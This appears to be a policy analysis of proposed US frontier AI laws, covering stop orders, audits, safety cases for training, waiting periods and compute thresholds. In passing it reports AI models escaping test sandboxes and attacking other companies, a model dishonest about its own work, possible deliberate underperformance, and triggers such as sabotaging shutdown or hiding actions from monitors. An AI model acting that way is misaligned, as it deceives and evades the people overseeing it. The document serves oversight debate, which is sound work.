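The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on the same scale as in SB 53. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster doesn't have to be close. Even an unreleased model with poor security might count as an imminent risk, because the definition covers storing a model as well as using it. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

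However, except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it in court on any other grounds. He couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, but 45 days is a long delay when competitors may overtake a model within months.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This would discourage improvised measures like the export order against Claude Fable 5, but might not prevent them. Officials could describe the next jailbreak as a national security threat short of a catastrophe and use export controls again.

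OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits. This was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third parties to assess developers' work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill, perhaps without her co-author. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits on recursive self-improvement. According to the same report, Obernolte had not signed on. Wider reporting could close the gap in the example if it covered dangerous test results. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*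 (2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic circulated a private draft bill among members of Congress before the November elections. It would give the government less power than the FRONTIER Act would. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly.

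In the example, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk, as under the FRONTIER Act. But the department couldn't stop the release on its own. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to do so, and show that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

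Anthropic's proposed bill uses the same figures as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, including the 50-death threshold. The threshold refers to the size of the disaster a model might cause, so officials could act before anyone died. Some coverage, including Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, nonetheless treated the number of deaths as the scandal.

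A more serious limit is that the draft covers only harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the audit had instead found that the model could help make nerve gas, the Secretary could act under the FRONTIER Act, which covers chemical weapons, but the judge would have no ground to act under Anthropic's draft. This omission is strange, because Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy* treats chemical and biological weapons together.

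Requiring officials to go to a judge first protects developers from action based on weak evidence or spite. Anthropic has reason to worry about both. It lost two models in June to an export order whose basis it disputed, and the Trump administration had already banned it from Pentagon contracts in February, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

Needing a judge's order would cause some delay, though it may be short. American judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so in an emergency, so the extra step would hardly matter with three weeks left before the release. It would matter more if the model were already on sale and helping someone. The burden of proof is a larger problem. Competent assessors might dispute the evidence on whether the model could replace a skilled biologist, but the judge would have to decide the question, and any doubt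 would favour the developer.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's power to stop a model is weaker, but its whistleblower protections are stronger, since the July text of the FRONTIER Act has none.

### The SAFE AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, is so far only an outline. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released it on 19 November. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, have outsiders check developers' work, and impose civil penalties.

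It would also create a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement doesn't specify which official would use this authority or what evidence they would need, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the wording. In the example, the model won't be on sale for three weeks, so it is arguably a serious danger but not an immediate one. A strict reading of "immediate" might make officials wait until just before the release.

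The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the events that would allow an order include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, pursuing a goal its developer never intended, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. The department would have to match its order to the danger, for example by limiting access before demanding a full shutdown.

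This bill probably wouldn't help in the example. A model that answers a request for help with a weapon is doing what the user asked, which is not a loss of control. The bill also applies only to companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so an unreleased model seems to be exempt. The bill is better suited to a commercial agent that goes wrong, and its threshold for harm is far lower than those of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft.

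Senator Maria Cantwell, a senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has written principles with broader reporting duties. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), developers would have to report material safety incidents promptly, including loss of control over agents, failures of critical safeguards, unsafe recursive self-improvement and dangerous cyber capabilities. Including cyber capabilities is useful because developers would have to report them before anyone had misused them. If her principles treated biological capabilities the same way, the developer in the example would have to report the finding itself.

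### Testing and approval before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the government test models before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would set up a testing programme within 90 days, and some of the tests would be classified. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Those that refused couldn't release their models and would face steep daily fines.

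In the example, the department might find the danger before the auditor did. But the bill apparently requires the developer only to take part in the tests, not to pass them. A developer that handed over everything and got an alarming result could still release the model unless some other law prevented it. The bill would make the department produce a plan for permanent federal oversight, so the tests may be meant as a first step.

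The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework with the same weakness. It would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate each model before release, but CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If the agency had too few testers, it would have little effect on releases, even if the law looked strict.

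Other proposals rely more on the government's judgement. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a paper from November 2026, proposes that the government set hazard levels and that examiners be resident in the companies. A resident examiner could learn of the audit's finding almost at once, and the developer couldn't dismiss it by using its own definition of a dangerous capability. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a framework for a National AI Charter Act that would require approval before release.

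Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted the government to have safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting rules that would give it a clearer view of the industry, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences to release or even develop the models. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities and might have been excessive for the models of 2023. A model that its own developer rates Critical for hacking is much closer to what they had in mind.

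Requiring approval before release changes the example because the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough, and nobody has to show that a disaster is imminent. The model stays unreleased until the authority agrees. Doubt would therefore count against the developer, rather than in its favour as under Anthropic's draft. The burden of proof could well determine the outcome for biological weapons, because nobody can run the experiment that would settle how dangerous the model is.

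| Proposal | Who learns of the finding | Who can stop the release | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | The Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours, if the verification organisation thinks the risk is imminent | The Secretary | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding after 45 days at most |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours, if the evaluator thinks the risk is imminent | A federal judge, if the department asks | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
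| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Not settled in the announcement | Federal officials with emergency authority | Serious and immediate danger |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | The Department of Energy, if its own tests reveal the danger | Apparently nobody, if the developer has taken part in the tests | Only a refusal to take part would block release |
| Approval regime | The approving authority, before release | The authority, by withholding permission | Nothing, because the developer has to prove its case |

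A rule can strictly control a model's release but do little about the risks before it. While waiting for approval, a developer could keep using the model internally, where thieves might steal it or it might help build a more dangerous successor. The FRONTIER Act gives the government less power over ordinary releases than an approval regime would, but its emergency orders also cover development and internal use.

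### Federal override of state law

Several of these proposals would replace state laws as well as add federal ones. Technology companies and the White House have long wanted a single national rule. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president has no power to eliminate state AI laws. Congress can, so the wording of a federal bill matters more than that of an executive order.

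The June discussion draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing it, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The lawmakers expected companies to use the clause in court against all kinds of state measures.

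The July text of the FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the reporting and audit rules. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on general laws that the bill would not change.

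California could lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework rules up to a year before their federal replacements applied. Large developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and very large ones would have a year after the first suitable verification organisation was licensed. The clause on state law has no such delay. Congress could easily close the gap by making that clause and the federal framework rules take effect on the same day.

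Trahan's November summary turns the override into a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would be replaced by the federal 72-hour deadline, but the 48-hour deadline that Newsom's experts proposed would stand. Courts would have to decide harder cases, such as whether a state law is more protective if it covers more companies but requires less of each. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also describe their proposal as a floor.

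Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Yeni Şafak contrasts this with the company's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent if the draft would be a strong law, which is disputed.

The industry's main argument is cost. An economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and states passed 131 of those in 2025 alone. The three laws on frontier safety are very similar, so following all of them can't account for much of that cost.

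### The debate over government approval

The case for government standards begins with the companies' conflict of interest. Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and attack other companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, doubts that any measure will address the new risks unless it changes companies' incentives to test their models and fix the problems they find. A rule that keeps a model off the market until the developer fixes a fault changes those incentives more directly than a $1 million fine.

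Dean Ball, a writer who has worked in government, prefers to leave development unregulated. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he proposes that the largest developers disclose how they manage risk, that injured people rely on existing liability law, and that states hold off on several kinds of AI law for three years. Liability works reasonably well for harms a company can afford to pay for. But no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the prospect of being sued gives companies too little reason to prevent one.

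Critics worry that requiring approval would protect the largest companies from competition. Lawfare published an argument that early rules favour the firms best able to comply, and that firms without rivals have less reason to pursue disruptive ideas. Obernolte and Trahan tried to avoid this by exempting small developers. A company that had spent $10 billion in three years could easily afford a verification organisation that charged several million dollars a year. Delay is a more serious concern, because a challenger with one product and impatient investors may suffer more from a two-month wait than Google would. An approval authority would therefore need firm deadlines.

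If the authority misses a review deadline, either the model goes on sale without a proper review or the developer waits indefinitely. But there are few frontier models to review. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. For GPT-6 Astra, about 20 working days passed between OpenAI's warning on 7 August and the start of the rollout. A 20-day review, which AEF-1 describes as a common minimum, would barely have delayed the release if it had started right after the warning, though the reviewers would have needed a nearly final model.

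Political abuse is a bigger worry, because officials who approve models can punish a company they dislike by asking more questions, and it is difficult to prove a bad motive for delay. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection by requiring the Secretary to give reasons, tell Congress within three days and publish final orders. But a political appointee would make the decision. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, and must consult this official but can ignore the advice. In the June draft, CAISI would have run the system of outside audits, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Anthropic's plan to require a court order offers the best protection of these proposals. A compromise would let the Secretary stop a model at once but require a judge to confirm the order within a few days.

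Leaving officials without legal power wouldn't remove the danger of abuse either. In the Fable 5 case, they used a law meant for something else and published no clear standard. A law that defines what officials must prove could restrain both them and the companies.

Officials might also become too friendly with developers and gradually adopt their view of acceptable risk, since developers employ most of the experts and could hire an examiner at several times a government salary. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem for private reviewers. A verification organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives reviewers a good reason to report weaknesses in writing. But the developer chooses the organisation, and the bill protects licensed organisations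 from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct.

The last common objection is that approval would help China, since a delay in Washington doesn't slow a developer in Beijing. But under a release rule, an American company could keep using its best model for research while it waited, and would mainly lose sales. Losing a few weeks of revenue might slow later research, but seems unlikely to decide which country leads. Emergency orders would have even less effect, because they apply only to models that look dangerous. An American model released with weak safeguards would also be available to China's hackers. The objection is much stronger against limits on training, which would slow the research itself.

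None of the proposals would do much about a dangerous foreign model whose weights anyone can download. The FRONTIER Act could in principle apply to a Chinese developer that does business in the United States, but an order against that developer wouldn't remove the copies that Americans already had.

These objections apply more strongly to requiring approval for every release than to a power to stop dangerous models. But to use a stop order, officials have to learn of the danger in time and then prove it. In the example, they would learn of it only if the right kind of auditor had found it.

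### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses in the elections on 3 November. From January they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Bills that haven't passed expire with the old Congress in early January, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

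Democrats need at least four Republican votes in the Senate to pass most bills, because ending debate normally takes 60 votes. Some Republicans are clearly interested. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the Republican leader John Thune has drafted a bill on catastrophic risk with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

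Trump could then veto the bill. He has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

In March the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state laws. Trump might accept audits and stop orders in return, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act offered roughly that exchange. Under Trahan's revision, states could still go further, which makes the exchange less attractive to Trump and the industry. But many Democrats oppose giving up state laws, and they will control the committees that write the next version.

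## Rules that apply before and during training

Most of the bills in Congress would bring in outsiders shortly before a model's release. By then the model has existed for months, and its developer may have used it for much of that time. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued for earlier checks. OpenAI published guidelines that require its executives to approve a safety argument for each large reinforcement-learning run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted Congress to regulate training and internal use.

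### Why a check at release can come too late

A thief who copies a model's weights during training gets the model before the developer has added most of its safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considered that number representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. Many of the issues were presumably minor, but one serious flaw may be enough for a thief to steal the weights.

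Models can also do damage during testing. Besides the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists one by Meta's Muse and three by Google's Gemini. Gemini attacked the three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Outside testing carries some of the risk it is meant to reduce. Irregular, which also tested Astra, was running Meta's test when a misconfiguration gave Muse internet access.

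Pressure to release a model can affect its safety long before there is a release to review. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story, reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time.

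An unreleased model can also help to build its successor. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* explains the worry that the gains from such recursive self-improvement could grow with each generation. No model can yet build its successor without people, but Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. If a model writes subtly bad code or produces flawed training data, its successor may inherit the fault before any outsider has examined either model. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the study of how laws define deployment, warns that recursive self-improvement could outpace a company's own oversight without anyone outside noticing.

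A developer that decides not to release a model may still train others from the same base model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was sometimes dishonest about what it had done, but the company hopes to train later GPT-6 models from Astra's base model, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Existing rules only partly cover the period before and during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the European and Californian laws, applies its risk procedures to internal models only "in some cases", when a model might evade the company's oversight. Those procedures apparently would not cover an employee's misuse of an internal model.

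### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, the day news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it writes that this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

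Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This is hard to apply to training because, unlike an aircraft maker with a finished design, a developer starting a run has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet and will change every day. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) nonetheless proposes that developers also use safety cases during development, including training and fine-tuning, to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

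OpenAI wants the argument to cover three layers of protection, starting with the training itself. AI agents and people check the training tasks for flaws that would let a model earn rewards by cheating, and the developer tracks how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Automated graders must not see the model's written reasoning, because a model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that looks harmless.

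Containment is the second layer. The developer uses partly trained versions of its models to attack the sandboxes and find gaps before an agent finds them by accident. It also records the agents' actions in storage that nobody can later alter. The third layer is live monitoring. A serious alert goes to a person on call, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They also leave out pretraining. OpenAI now requires a safety review before internal use, which partly fills the gap.

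### The argument for one training run

Suppose a developer wants to train hacking agents for 30 days and has to show that none of them will attack anyone outside. A very small safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | During the 30 days, no agent will reach a computer outside the research cluster |
| Evidence | The cluster has no internet connection. The developer's strongest models tried 1,000 times to get out and failed. The monitor caught 98 of 100 staged escapes |
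| Assumptions | The models that tried to get out were as good at hacking as the new one will be on day 30, and they really tried. The engineers know every service the agents can touch. The automatic pause works |
| What would defeat it | An agent gets out. Someone finds a new flaw in the sandbox. A partly trained version turns out to be much better at hacking than the models in the escape test. An engineer connects a new tool |

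A test in which 1,000 escape attempts all fail can't rule out, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of nearly 0.3 per cent. If each attempt had a 0.3 per cent chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would all fail about 5 per cent of the time. If the agents carried out a million tasks during the run and tried to escape in every one, up to 3,000 escapes would be consistent with the test result.

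Most agents wouldn't try to escape, so the true number should be far lower. But a developer who counted on this would be relying on the agents' good behaviour as well as the sandbox, and would have to supply evidence for that too. The monitor helps only if it catches an escape early enough to stop it, and only if real escapes resemble the staged ones.

Writing down the assumptions is probably the most useful part of making a safety case. A safety case for OpenAI's July hacking test would presumably have assumed that agents in separate sandboxes couldn't work together. If someone had been required to defend that assumption, they might have found the route that let 1,200 agents share a message board.

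The guidelines also include a plan for pausing runs when an assumption fails. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, discovering a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, triggers the plan for every run that depends on that argument.

### Who judges OpenAI's argument

According to 卜, the first critic is an employee outside the group that wrote the safety case. This employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is also personally responsible for the argument, and OpenAI counts safety in performance reviews.

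These arrangements are better than requiring a single signature. A veto lets one worried executive stop a run that the others want, and the dissent gives that executive something to cite. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and at least one of them is responsible for speeding up research. The board's Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case, and auditors must get enough access to check it, but neither appears to have a veto. Thezvi would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, so that it doesn't rest with one level of management.

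He thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it actually carried out the full list, but he doubts that this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. One of his objections is that OpenAI doesn't clearly count an attempted escape as an incident when a safeguard stops it. That objection seems right, since even a failed attempt weakens the case for trusting the model.

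The guidelines also depend on staff willing to write a frank dissent. Jasmine Wang, who co-led OpenAI's safety-case programme, was one of the three researchers the company dismissed in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders replied that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

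### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. It would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News gives a full account of them:

1. Developers must assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
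2. A government agency, or third parties that the government licenses, must test and audit models. Officials can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators get access close to an employee's.
4. A developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
5. Officials can stop the training or use of a model that reaches a given level of capability without safety and security measures to match.

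Amodei wants federal law mostly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he wouldn't shield companies from lawsuits because they complied. His proposal goes well beyond the draft bill Anthropic circulated a few weeks earlier, under which only a judge could halt a model.

The assessment before training would cover alignment, monitoring and security, according to Mathur. The developer can't test the new model yet, so it would have to argue from the previous model, the training plan and the protection around the weights. Useful questions would include whether the previous model was hard to monitor and whether the new one will use a method likely to make monitoring harder. Before internal use, the developer can test the model itself. It also has to decide what to let the model do, because one that only answers questions is much less dangerous than one that can start training runs.

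Amodei's second principle would let officials stop a training run because of the risks of internal use. California's emergency office already receives summaries of those risks, but it can't stop a run because of them.

Thezvi supports the requirement but thinks a company could easily game it. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, which suggests to him that a company can submit one text for the law and keep another for real decisions. Independent audits of the reports, which Amodei also wants, would help if the auditors could compare the reports with what staff did and had a standard for what a report must contain.

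### The waiting period

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because the wait would make little difference at today's pace but a large difference if AI research became much faster.

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build one generation of models, and each new generation halves the time needed for the next. The following generations would take 60 days, 30 days, 15 days and so on, and the developer could in theory build any number of them within 240 days. With a 60-day wait after each generation, it would have only two by day 240. However fast research became, the developer could then build at most about six generations a year, or four with a 90-day wait.

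Real research wouldn't speed up so neatly, because experiments take time and chips are limited. According to *Mint*, a self-improving AI would probably face these limits at first. But nobody knows how long they would last, and a waiting period would still apply if they disappeared.

The wait would also give people time to study the new model. Sixty days include about 43 working days, far more than outside testers had with Astra. If outside evaluators could use the whole wait, they could run the longer tests they now have to skip, and the developer would have the results before the model had shaped its successor.

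A waiting period limits how often a model can help to build a better one, but not how much better each one is, so a developer could still make a single dangerous leap. The rule would also need careful wording to prevent evasion. If it applied only to "much more capable" models, a developer could proceed in many steps, each too small to count. If the wait started when training ended, the developer could use partly trained versions for research before then. Lawmakers could deal with both problems by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, and by covering every version that staff can use.

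The exemption for safety work, which Anthropic includes in its own trial, is harder to police. A method that stops a model from cheating on coding tasks makes the model both safer and better at coding. Researchers might not know whether to count such work as safety research, and a dishonest manager could use that label for almost anything.

California's experts have proposed limits on recursive self-improvement too, but without a fixed waiting period.

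### Computing power and capability as triggers

Amodei's fifth principle requires officials to decide how capable a model is before they can say which protections it needs. Most existing laws start from computing power instead. Amodei took that approach in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to the summary in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026), he wanted compulsory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, based on American aviation regulation.

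| | Compute limit | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The number of calculations used in training | What a model can do in tests |
| When anyone can apply it | Before training, from the developer's plans | Once there is a model to test, including a partly trained one |
| How a developer can evade it | Train more efficiently, split the work or copy a larger model's answers | Test badly, choose easy tests or train the model to fail them |
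| Honest mistakes | Large but harmless models count, and small dangerous ones don't | Testers miss abilities that users later find |

Officials can apply a compute limit before training because they can estimate how much compute a run will use. Suppose a company plans to use 100,000 chips, each capable of a thousand trillion operations a second, and expects to get 40 per cent of that speed in practice. The run will pass 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, after about 29 days. An official who knew how many chips the company had reserved and for how long could calculate before the run began whether it would cross the threshold.

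But computing power is a poor measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and give it much of the same ability with a fraction of the computing power. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, so a company can't evade the law just by dividing a training run into stages. The count still doesn't reflect new algorithms that make each operation more useful.

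A capability threshold addresses the danger directly, but it is only as reliable as the test used to measure capability. Testers who give a model poor tools or too little time will underrate it, whether they mean to or not. A model could also underperform on purpose, and OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch Astra doing so. Before a model is trained, a threshold can only be applied to a forecast of its capabilities.

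OpenAI has suggested a measure between the two. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company wants developers to agree on successive thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate. They would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words.

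Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining and can predict it fairly well from smaller runs. Unlike a count of operations, it also reflects better algorithms. But it is a poor measure of what a model learns in later training, when much of its skill with software tools develops. The score also depends on which text the developer uses, so two companies would have to agree on the text before comparing scores.

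The first check under OpenAI's plan would be how well people can monitor the model, but the company hasn't specified a threshold for passing.

A sensible law would probably use both triggers. Planned computing power could determine which developers must notify officials and assess their risks before a run, and tests during the run could determine which safeguards they need in order to continue. A developer that found a much more efficient method could still stay below the computing threshold, so officials would also need the power to apply the rules to a company based on what its earlier models could do.

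### Pauses and delays in 2026

Anthropic has voluntarily begun a trial of a 14-day wait after training ends, during which it won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable. Staff can use the model for safety and security work once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei argues, correctly, that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next. But a developer waiting 14 days each time could still produce up to 26 models a year, each used to develop the next, and careful tests before internal use might take much of the 14 days anyway.

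Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models on restricted clusters, and checks major new algorithms for safety before using them in training.

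Six weeks is a substantial delay if, as Amodei says, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Progress may have slowed by less than that, because Anthropic continued its small-scale research. The company has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic has suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before the announcement, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it was made.

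OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, followed incidents and alarming test results. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped using frontier models on its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet, then let jobs resume after checking each one. In August, it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*.

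Less than a month later, an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, which didn't include GPT-6.1 Astra. It isn't clear from the outside when this second pause ended. A chatbot query is harmless in itself, so OpenAI deserves some credit for treating it seriously. But the work done during the August pause hadn't closed the gap, which suggests that two weeks wasn't enough.

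### What outsiders can verify

The public can see when a company releases a model, but not when training starts or stops. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from public evidence that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November. Electricity use wouldn't reveal much either, because a data centre that has stopped training can use the same power to serve customers.

Evaluators inside a company can check more. METR's team at Anthropic could compare the date a model finished training with records of the research jobs that used it, if its access covers those records. At OpenAI, METR is examining the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and may see whether staff followed the safety guidelines. Such checks could confirm that a particular run stopped, but not that the company had no other runs. Ruling out other runs would take a level 3 audit, which Brundage and colleagues considered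 very difficult.

An industry-wide speed limit would need that level of assurance. Officials could require developers to report every large block of computing and what they used it for, and check the reports against data-centre operators' records. A developer that owned its data centres would be harder to check.

### Objections from both sides

Some safety researchers think Amodei's plan would still allow a catastrophe. In Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objected that the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The length of the waiting periods partly supports him, since it would still allow four to six generations of models a year, much faster than anything governments have had to deal with.

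Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to judging models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so official approval might only help companies to continue dangerously. This is a strong argument against capability thresholds but a weaker one against the waiting period, which doesn't require proof that a particular model is dangerous.

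Others want to stop development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Thezvi, reports Christiano's view that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If he is roughly right, a law that Congress has not yet drafted could come too late.

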